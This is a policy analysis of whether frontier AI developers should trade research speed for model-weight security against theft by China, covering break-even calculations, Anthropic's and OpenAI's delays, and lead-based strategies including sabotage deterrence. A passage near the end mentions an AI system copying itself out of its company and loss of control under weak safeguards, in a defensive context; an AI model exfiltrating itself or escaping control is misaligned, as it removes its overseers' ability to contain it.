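Spending on security slows a developer mainly if the money would otherwise have bought compute. The Institute for Progress's estimate of the American compute advantage implies that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months. At that rate, a company that moved 5 per cent of its compute budget into security would lose

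3.25 × log₂(1 / 0.95) ≈ 0.24 months

or about a week. Moving its best engineers could cost much more, because they are harder to replace than chips.

No frontier developer seems to have published an estimate of how much SL4 or SL5 would cost it or slow it down. RAND describes the effect of its security levels for algorithmic insights only in words, from "minimal" to "severe". Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Companies have to list such risks in a prospectus, so the warning is little help in estimating how large the slowdown would be.

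### The break-even

If security slows a developer by a share *s* for *T* months, it costs *sT* months of lead. Cutting the theft probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ saves, on average, (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*f*(*L* − *G*) months. Security therefore pays for itself on average if

*s* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*f*(*L* − *G*) / *T*

In the earlier worked example, the nominal lead *L* is nine months, a thief would still be two months behind (*G* = 2), and it would achieve 80 per cent of the possible catch-up (*f* = 0.8). Suppose new security measures cut the chance of theft over a year from 50 to 25 per cent. They would save an average of 0.25 × 0.8 × 7 = 1.4 months of lead, so the developer could accept a slowdown of up to about 12 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much any set of security measures reduces the chance of theft.

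The rule is slightly too strict if the theft comes late in the year, because by then the slowdown has already shortened the lead and there is less left to lose. For a theft at the very end of the year, the break-even rises to about 15 per cent.

A developer may care more about having enough time for a particular plan than about its average lead. For example, it may need to be six months ahead at the end of the year, when it intends to start a long safety programme.

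| Security | Slowdown | Mean lead at the end of the year | Chance of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | None | 6.2 months | 50% |
| Improved | 5% | 7.0 months | 75% |
| Improved | 10% | 6.4 months | 75% |
| Improved | 20% | 5.2 months | 75% |
| Improved | 25% | 4.6 months | 75% |
| Improved | 30% | 4.0 months | 0% |

At a slowdown of 20 per cent, security shortens the average lead by a month but makes the plan much more likely to succeed. The developer gives up months it could have spared to protect the six it needs. Above 25 per cent, the plan fails even without a theft, because the slowdown alone uses up more than three of the nine months.

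The case for security is weaker if *f* is 0.45, which is the middle of the range suggested earlier and more realistic for a theft today. The same cut in theft probability then saves only 0.8 months, and the break-even on the average lead falls to about 7 per cent. The limit for the six-month plan is still 25 per cent, because a theft would leave the developer with 5.9 months, just short of the six it needs.

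### Two real slowdowns

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said the company wanted time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic moved staff to safety and security projects from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, the teams that make its models more capable.

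Anthropic has also paused the general release of some new models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* covers both decisions and quotes Amodei on "costly delays". Anthropic loses sales by holding back a finished model, but it can still use the model for its own research, and competitors can't distil it in the meantime. Putting off pretraining, by contrast, delays the next generation of models.

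A six-week delay is about 1.4 months, the same amount of lead that the security measures in the worked example save. On those figures, the security work would make up for the delay if it cut the chance of theft over the following year from 50 to 25 per cent. With an *f* of 0.45, it would have to cut the chance by about 44 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work.

That comparison is probably too harsh on Anthropic. The delay was also meant to improve alignment, so only part of it should be attributed to security, and the new defences should last longer than a year. Smaller-scale work is continuing in the meantime. According to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei says in a footnote to his essay that this work will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

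But Anthropic now makes more progress in six weeks than it used to. METR, whose researchers reviewed the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reports. At that pace, losing six weeks sets Anthropic back as much as losing 12 weeks would have in late 2025.

Outsiders can't confirm how much time Anthropic lost. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic moved something. Investors didn't seem to mind, since the shares closed almost 16 per cent higher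 on the day of the essay. However, a stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy.

OpenAI's halt in August 2026 was narrower. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of capability, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened security controls, Reuters reported. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might be skilled at cyberattacks, so the halt was meant to keep a potentially dangerous model under control, not specifically to protect the company's lead.

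A selective halt like this can set a developer back much less than a general delay. If 30 per cent of the work on a model stops for two weeks, the developer loses roughly four days of progress. The affected teams also have a good reason to meet the new requirements quickly.

### Why one company spends too little on security

The break-even above applies to the lead over China, but an American company usually has closer competitors at home. A 12 per cent slowdown over a year would set the company back 1.4 months, or 70 per cent of a two-month lead over another American company. Protecting the leader's weights would do little to offset that loss, because a competitor two months behind would gain almost nothing by stealing them.

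Suppose two American companies are level with each other and nine months ahead of China, and each has a 50 per cent chance of losing its weights to China this year. Either can cut its own risk to 25 per cent by giving up half a month of progress. If the risks are independent and the other values are those of the worked example, the results are:

| Which companies improve security | Chance that China steals at least one model | Mean American lead | First company's position |
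|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 4.8 months | Level |
| Only the first | 63% | 5.5 months | Half a month behind |
| Both | 44% | 6.1 months | Level |

Both companies do better if both improve their security than if neither does. But a company that acts alone takes on the whole delay and shares the benefit with its competitor, which can use the extra half-month to win customers. If each waits for the other, the country stays in the top row.

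Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. The condition kept the company from falling behind by slowing down alone, but one rival's refusal would release it from the pledge. Its latest delay doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

In April 2025, Dean judged that frontier companies had little incentive to tighten security that year, because freely available models were close to the frontier and the companies gained more from letting many employees work with the weights. He expected this to change in 2026, once models could speed up AI research and a small lead could grow. Anthropic's delay fits that forecast, though one company's decision is limited evidence about the industry.

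Amodei accepts that commercial competition causes a "race to the bottom" but thinks recruitment can counteract it. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This probably works better for practices that candidates can see, such as a published safety policy, than for server security, which they can't easily assess. Strict security may even put some candidates off.

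### How companies could share the cost

Companies could do some of the security research together. If four companies each need a month of engineering time to build the same secure software, they would lose much less time by building it once and sharing it. None of them would fall behind the others, and the least secure company, which may be China's easiest target, would gain the most. The companies would still have to keep some details private to avoid helping attackers, and shared software would not remove the daily delays from reviews and restricted access.

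A common standard would remove more of the competitive penalty because every company would have to slow down. In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies set standards together without waiting for legislation, and that outside evaluators work within each company to check compliance. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies need a predictable and verifiable pace across the frontier instead of one-off decisions to slow down.

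Amodei's November proposals would make some of this compulsory. The government could block the training or use of models whose security was too weak for their capabilities. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists attempts to breach the protection of weights and algorithmic secrets among the tests he wants. It also argues that the regulation would favour Anthropic because it would rely on institutions connected to the company and its investors. That is a reason for the government to choose the testers itself. A test of whether a skilled team can steal the weights would also be harder to bias in a company's favour than a review of its written policies.

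Checking compliance creates a security risk, because every evaluator with an employee's access is another person who could leak secrets. Zvi writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A standard might therefore need a small group of vetted inspectors who test security without seeing the company's research.

Even a perfect domestic standard would reduce the United States' lead over China somewhat, because it would slow every American company. Zvi thinks the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The break-even gives that view some support, as long as the slowdown stays well below the limits calculated above.

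### How long SL5 would take

Dean estimates that raising the security of model weights from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months, even as a top-priority government effort with help from AI systems better at cybersecurity than any human. Security professionals polled at workshops largely agreed that companies would need government help to reach SL5. There was some agreement that it would take more than six months and the highest level of government support.

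In Dean's forecast, China reaches this level of security for model weights a few months before the United States. China starts centralizing its AI work under state protection in mid-2026 and concentrates it in one development zone, while American data centres are spread across many sites. The United States does not protect its algorithmic secrets to the same level until 2028.

The SL5 Task Force's goal is for companies that have prepared in advance to switch within six months. This would shorten the final step, leaving less time for a thief to steal the weights before it is complete. If the risk of theft stays at 50 per cent a year until the work is finished, the chance of losing the weights during the transition is 50 per cent if it takes 12 months and about 29 per cent if it takes six.

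## Which strategies need a lead, and whether security must come first

How much delay a developer or government should accept for security depends on how it plans to use its lead. It might use the lead to work on safety, to stop its rivals altogether or to negotiate from a strong position. It might also do without a lead and threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to pull far ahead.

| Strategy | Lead it needs | Effect of one theft |
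|---|---|---|
| Slowing down to work on safety | As long as the slowdown, or less if the follower slows too | A two-year lead would probably still be long enough, but a nine-month lead might not |
| Stopping rivals with one decisive action | Long enough to finish before a rival has a similar model | Could defeat the plan even if the leader stays ahead |
| Bargaining from strength | No fixed length, but it has to last through years of talks | Weakens the leader's position without ending it |
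| Deterrence by sabotage | None | Small if the thief is a rival power, serious if it is a terrorist group |

### Slowing down to work on safety

In 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months making its AI safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he saw "no options", because Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate the United States. He wanted export controls on chips to create this lead because they hold China back without forcing American companies to hurry.

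The table below uses the formula for the effective lead to show how well this plan would survive a theft. It gives the American position after six months of safety work, assuming that the leader makes no other progress in that time, the follower keeps its usual speed, and *G* is two months.

| Lead at the start | No theft | Theft, *f* = 0.45 | Theft, *f* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 18 months ahead | 8.1 months ahead | 0.4 months ahead |
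| Nine months | 3 months ahead | About level | 2.6 months behind |

Amodei's two-year lead would still leave a margin after one theft, but only about 12 days if the thief achieved 80 per cent of the possible catch-up. Today's lead of about nine months would leave none, even against a less capable thief.

These results are probably too pessimistic, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from a leader that slowed down. ChinaTalk calls learning from the leader "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. Besides distilling American models, a follower can wait a few months and buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of what the leader paid. If American companies delayed releasing their finished models by an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might not shrink at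 all. Limiting American companies' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

In Gan's model, with the values used earlier, a leader with a 1.6-month lead could stop completely for six months. Theft would undermine this too, because holding a model back keeps it from customers who would distil it, but not from a thief inside the company's network. If the stolen model also doubled the speed of the thief's own research, a 3.4-month lead would allow a pause of about six months instead of ten.

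Amodei (2026) has since asked for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that researchers can learn a great deal about them from today's models.

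A year or two is longer than the present American lead, so the United States could gain that much time and stay ahead only if China also slowed down, because of an agreement, tighter chip controls or a lack of new American models to copy. According to The Indian Express, Amodei says American companies should not slow down unilaterally if Chinese laboratories are free to keep advancing. He also lists protection against model theft among the measures that would preserve the lead.

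### Stopping rivals with one decisive action

A leader might instead use its most advanced AI to stop its rivals from ever catching up, for example by disabling their data centres or gaining overwhelming military superiority. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call complete superiority a "strategic monopoly" and advise against seeking it. They suggest that AI might provide it by, for example, finding an enemy's hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building a missile defence that leaves the enemy unable to strike back.

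The lead has to last from when the leader has a capable enough model until the action is complete. That could be a short time if AI made research much faster. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. If military research sped up as much, a nine-month lead would give the leader seven and a half years' worth of research before its rival had a similar model. If a theft cut the lead to 3.4 months, as in the original worked example, the leader would get less than three years' worth.

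After the research is done, somebody still has to build the weapons and train people to use them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. A cyberattack might need a lead of only weeks, while a new missile defence could need one of many years.

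A theft can ruin this strategy even if the leader stays ahead. By the earlier estimate, the leader would be 2.6 to 5.4 months ahead after the theft of an internal model that speeds up research. If the action takes four months, the rival might have a comparable model in time to defend itself or act first. A leader that didn't know about the theft might attack, believing its rival had no defence.

### Bargaining from strength

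According to The Indian Express, Amodei also argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years could give the United States and China more room to negotiate limits later. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and might later seek a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Until then, he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

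No particular number of months would be enough. The lead has to be large enough for China to prefer limits to a race, and it has to last until the two sides agree. The second condition makes this strategy unusually vulnerable to theft, because the risk accumulates over the years:

| Yearly chance of theft | Chance of at least one theft in three years | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% |
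| 26% | 59% | 78% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% |

After a theft, the United States would still have the advantage of more chips, and it could offer access to them in exchange for limits. But if the theft stayed secret, China would know that it was closer to the frontier than American negotiators believed, so it might refuse terms that they expected it to accept.

It is also unclear whether a larger lead would make China more willing to agree. An opinion article in The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. In one possible outcome, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, this stops when the follower becomes more worried about a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls. If that is right, evidence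 of danger that convinced Chinese officials might do more for an agreement than several extra months of lead. Amodei similarly told advocates of a pause, in his ChinaTalk interview, that producing such evidence should be their first task.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that needs no lead, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on advanced AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether the state succeeded or lost control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that this deterrence already exists.

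They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

A state would struggle to defend against all of this. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still attack it.

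A theft by a rival superpower does little harm to this strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues count stealing weights as a form of covert sabotage, and a theft that narrows the gap gives both sides less reason to fear a monopoly. Theft by terrorists would do more harm, because the threat of sabotage restrains only those who have something to lose. The strategy therefore still requires good security, but against weaker attackers.

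Its main weakness is that each state has to know what the other is building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that stability would require both sides to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. The New Indian Express article points out that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a site's code and report only whether it complied, but they call this speculative.

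Precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme show that sabotage can be done, but that case did not involve two nuclear powers deterring each other. The United States could also mistake a spy who breaks into an American data centre to copy a model for a saboteur, and might retaliate for an attack that nobody had planned.

### The argument for putting security first

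The fullest early case for putting security first is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. He argued that American money, industry and talent would not matter if China could steal the finished model or the methods behind it.

Aschenbrenner was most afraid that China would steal a model able to automate AI research just before automated research took off. China could then start making the same rapid progress, even if it had been far behind, and the United States would have to race through the most dangerous period with no time for precautions. He thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, such as six more months for alignment research, but a lead of one to two months would leave none.

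His argument rests on four premises:

- strategies that rely on a lead fail if a rival takes the weights
- theft is likely at present levels of security
- strong protection takes a long time to build
- nobody can undo a theft.

He concluded that "basically nothing else we do" about national competition or AI safety would matter unless security improved soon. He accepted that security might slow research, but argued that the country would do better to move at 90 per cent of the speed and keep its advantage than to lose all of it to theft. That comparison assumes that poor security gives China everything at once. By the earlier break-even calculation, a 10 per cent slowdown was worth accepting if *f* was 0.8, but slightly too large if *f* was 0.45.

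Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for human-level AI to China within 12 to 24 months, or by about the middle of 2026. China is still about seven months behind, so no leak has erased the lead. But he expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 or 14 months if China could not follow so closely. Leaks may therefore have taken away much of the United States' potential lead, as he feared, although the public evidence points more to distillation than to stolen research.

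### How much compute limits the damage

Aschenbrenner's premise that a theft defeats any strategy based on a lead is too broad. It holds well for a decisive action and fairly well for a six-month safety programme, at least while the lead is about nine months. It holds less well when the lead is two years, and negotiators would still have something to bargain with after a theft.

The usual objection is that China has too few chips to make full use of a stolen model, which is why the earlier estimate of *f* for a theft today was only 0.3 to 0.6. One of Aschenbrenner's two replies was that China might build far more computing capacity than the United States, since it could more easily supply a data centre with 100 gigawatts of power. That has not happened so far. China makes too few advanced chips, and Amodei argued in July 2026 that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States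 without American chips, according to NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*.

His other reply, that China might be less cautious, is stronger. With an *f* of 0.45, a theft reduces a nine-month lead to 5.9 months. If American companies then test each new model for six months before using it and China does no testing, both countries start using equally capable models at about the same time. The chip shortage would still limit how many copies China could run, but the leader would have lost the time it wanted for safety.

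Compute will also protect the leader less as models get better at research. The premise is therefore only partly true of today's models, but it could become mostly true of the models Aschenbrenner worried about.

### Whether a determined state would succeed anyway

The evidence that theft is likely is good but indirect, because it comes from estimates of the laboratories' security and informal polls of professionals. The yearly probability of theft is much less certain.

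A sceptic can accept all this and conclude, contrary to Aschenbrenner, that if a determined state will get the weights whatever the company does, the company might as well save the money it would spend on security. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this view. They call security against the most capable states implausible and say that closing every route for spies could take years of extreme effort. They also warn that such measures would drive away talent, because at most American AI companies at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals and many others would struggle to get a security clearance.

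Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it could probably still succeed after a private company's crash programme to improve security. The expert believed that something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent. This is one person's estimate from 2024 and gives no time period, so it is weak evidence that any level of security would be enough.

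But imperfect security is still useful. If the yearly risk of theft is 50 per cent, a two-year plan has a 25 per cent chance of finishing without one. Halving the yearly risk raises that chance to 56 per cent. Even if China would certainly steal the weights eventually, delaying the theft by two years might be enough for the leader. States can also mount only a few top-priority operations at a time, so a company that can defeat the ordinary ones stops most of the attempts against it.

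Aschenbrenner took some comfort from his belief that Chinese leaders had not yet understood how important advanced AI would be, which meant that American companies only had to improve their security faster than Chinese spies increased their efforts. There is less reason for that comfort now. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told NDTV that the United States and China both see AI as one of their most important areas of strategic competition, if not the most important.

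### Whether a short plan could finish first

Protection against states takes a long time to build. Aschenbrenner wrote that it would probably need many years of preparation, because companies have to develop new hardware, redesign their computer clusters and learn from several rounds of mistakes. Even Dean's more optimistic estimate for reaching SL5 was 12 months.

A leader with a short plan might therefore do better to act at once. The chance of a theft during a three-month plan is only 16 per cent if the yearly risk is 50 per cent, and about 7 per cent if the yearly risk is 26 per cent. A leader that first spent a year improving its security would also be exposed to theft during that year.

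This argument works only if the plan is short and the leader is ready to carry it out. Safety research seldom meets those conditions, and Amodei wants a year or two for it. The calculation also assumes the risk is the same every month, but a state waiting for the most valuable model might try to steal it just when the leader starts its plan. If the risk rose to a yearly rate of 90 per cent during those three months, the chance of a theft would be 44 per cent.

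The long preparation time is a good reason to start early, but not to stop everything else until the work is complete. Aschenbrenner expected the government to demand strict security eventually. He thought companies would lose less research time by introducing it in stages than all at once in an emergency.

### What a theft makes permanent

Developers can't recall a stolen model, but Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce, truthfully or not, that they had hidden backdoors in their weights, so that a thief could never fully trust the copy. This might discourage some uses of the stolen model, but a state with good engineers could still study it and train its own model on the stolen model's answers.

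The loss of a lead is less permanent. In the worked example based on Gan's model, about seven months after a single theft, the lead had recovered from 3.4 months to six. A single theft might therefore be a serious but temporary setback for a country that wants to stay ahead, though seven months could be far too long for a country in the middle of a decisive action or a safety programme.

A model's dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a virus, remain after better models replace it. Hendrycks and colleagues think publicly releasing such a model's weights could be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to build biological weapons. Aschenbrenner makes a related point about Russia, Iran and North Korea. Similarly, governments try hard to stop nuclear weapons from spreading even to countries that would remain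 far behind in nuclear technology.

### Money and time for alignment

A company has a limited number of skilled people, and they cannot spend the same hours on both security and alignment. A well-protected model could still be dangerous if nobody had learned how to control it. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is likely if developers let AI take over AI research at full speed with today's safeguards, and strong security for the weights would not change that.

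The sacrifice is greater when the safety work already needs most of the lead. Suppose a company has a nine-month lead and a safety programme that would take six months. Moving 10 per cent of its staff to security would lengthen the programme to about 6.7 months, and moving 30 per cent would lengthen it to 8.6. Both fit within the lead, and the better security makes the company more likely to keep all nine months. If the programme already needed eight months, the company could move only about 11 per cent of its staff before the programme outlasted the lead.

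This is probably too pessimistic, because alignment researchers and security engineers have different skills. The company could instead take many of the people it needs from product teams, as Anthropic partly did during its delay.

Some security work also helps to contain a badly aligned model. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide to open problems in the field, lists an AI system copying itself out of a company as a threat alongside theft by states and terrorists, and proposes designing network protocols to prevent exfiltration. A limit on outbound data would slow both a thief and an AI system copying itself out, but background checks on staff would not stop the AI system. A company that cares mainly about alignment should therefore begin with measures that work against both threats.

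### Secrecy, scrutiny and concentrated power

Aschenbrenner's full programme would have AI researchers work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave, and would have the government threaten leakers with prison. These measures would make spying harder, but they would also discourage employees from warning the public about a dangerous model and make it difficult for outside researchers to check a company's claims.

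*Against Aschenbrenner* goes further, arguing that by describing AI as a matter of national security, Aschenbrenner helps bring about the dangerous world he warns of. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove threats to humanity's survival in the 20th century because they put national defence ahead of humanity's safety. On this view, a race becomes more likely once officials treat models as weapons and foreign researchers as possible spies.

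It also matters who controls a lead that nobody can steal. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on advanced AI could use it for surveillance and create an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Theft would spread that power to another government, but that government might use it no better.

The strength of these objections depends on what the company keeps secret. Keeping methods secret can have large benefits. Aschenbrenner tells how the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material that can control a nuclear reaction. German scientists then mismeasured graphite, had no American results to check against, and turned to heavy water, which was harder to obtain. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German bomb project, but the project also lacked money and official support.

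Brundage argues for guarding weights but not most methods, because protecting weights mainly restricts what people can copy, while keeping methods secret restricts what they know and say. An outside evaluator, for example, can test a model thoroughly without being able to copy its weights. Some security measures could also limit the power of a company's own leaders. Aschenbrenner proposed requiring several people to approve any code before it runs, which would make it harder for one executive to use the model secretly.

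But companies may use security as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. The New Indian Express article notes that Anthropic itself invites and contracts its embedded evaluators and keeps a "narrow" power to redact what they publish, whereas bank examiners work for a public supervisor. Evaluators with government clearances and a legal right of access could reduce this problem, though a government that used the models itself would not be a neutral supervisor.

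### Whether a secure lead invites sabotage

If China could neither steal an American model nor catch up by itself, it might try to destroy the project. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They argue that extreme security measures at AI companies would increase the risk of escalation. They recommend formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences.

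*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable. A state that can quietly disrupt a training run has an option between doing nothing and starting a war.

However, a company could make its weights almost impossible to steal and still be vulnerable to sabotage, because its data centres could depend on ordinary power lines and cooling systems that a rival could attack. Protection against theft and protection against sabotage overlap most in computer networks, because isolating a network keeps out both thieves and people who want to corrupt a training run. A government that wanted to preserve deterrence could therefore secure the weights but let inspectors see what kind of work its data centres were doing.

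For a rough comparison using the earlier numbers, suppose better security cuts the chance of theft in a year from 50 to 5 per cent, *f* is 0.45, and sabotage would wipe out the whole nine-month lead. Better security would then lengthen the average lead as long as it raised the chance of sabotage by less than about 16 percentage points. This counts only months of lead, and the acceptable increase would be much smaller if the comparison included the chance of a war between nuclear powers.

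The danger also depends on the leader's strategy. China has more reason to attack a project that aims for a monopoly than one that openly uses its time for safety tests.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that security must come first can mean quite different things, and the evidence supports some of them better than others.

**Security before everything.** In this version, a leader stops advancing its models until its security can withstand the most capable states. The claim depends on all four of Aschenbrenner's premises. Its biggest problem is that it also requires the follower to stay behind during the wait. If raising security to SL5 took 12 months and Chinese companies kept their present speed, they would pass a leader that had started nine months ahead. Even in Gan's model, where the follower slows down as it catches up, the lead would shrink to about 1.6 months.

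Aschenbrenner's conclusion sounds like this version, but his proposals do not go as far. He wanted a crash security programme to start immediately while research continued at about 90 per cent of its speed. He recognised, however, that a leader that prepared too late might have to choose between pressing ahead and handing its most advanced AI to China, or waiting for the security work and risking its lead.

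**Security in parallel, with a minimum level.** The company continues research while improving its defences, but it may not train or use a model until its security matches the model's capabilities. The case for this strategy assumes that theft is likely and would have serious consequences, but not that every theft would be a permanent disaster. Starting security work early allows for long preparation times.

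Amodei's legislative proposals take this form, and Anthropic's delay of its next model is a voluntary example. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework takes a similar approach.

The minimum should depend on how long the leader's plan will take. If a theft would defeat the plan and the leader wants a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one, the highest acceptable yearly risk is

1 − 0.9^(1/*T*)

where *T* is the plan's length in years. That gives 34 per cent for a three-month action, 19 per cent for a six-month safety programme and 5 per cent for two years of negotiation. The yearly risk of about 26 per cent calculated earlier from Dean's standard would be good enough only for the shortest of these plans.

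Enforcement is the weak point, because companies cannot measure their risk of theft precisely, and a company that is behind its rivals has a reason to judge its own security generously. Legal minimum security standards, checked by independent tests, would help within one country but would not bind developers in another.

**Security only for chosen models.** A company could also reserve its strictest protection for models whose theft would do exceptional harm. Brundage's argument for guarding the weights of the most capable models supports this approach. Hendrycks and colleagues also hold a form of it, but they want to keep models that could help make weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and they accept that a rival superpower might steal those models.

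This version relies least on the four premises, because theft has to be likely and very harmful only for some models. It also disrupts the least research. But the company has to recognise those models in time, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, when the weights may already have been stolen. This version also does little for a government that wants a strong bargaining position for several years, because a rival could keep stealing the less protected models and stay close behind.

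For a lead of about nine months, the evidence best supports improving security while using the lead, with a minimum level of security required. Waiting for complete security could use up the lead, while protecting only a few models would rely too much on the company predicting which ones matter. The minimum should be highest for unreleased models that can speed up AI research, because a rival would gain the most from stealing them.
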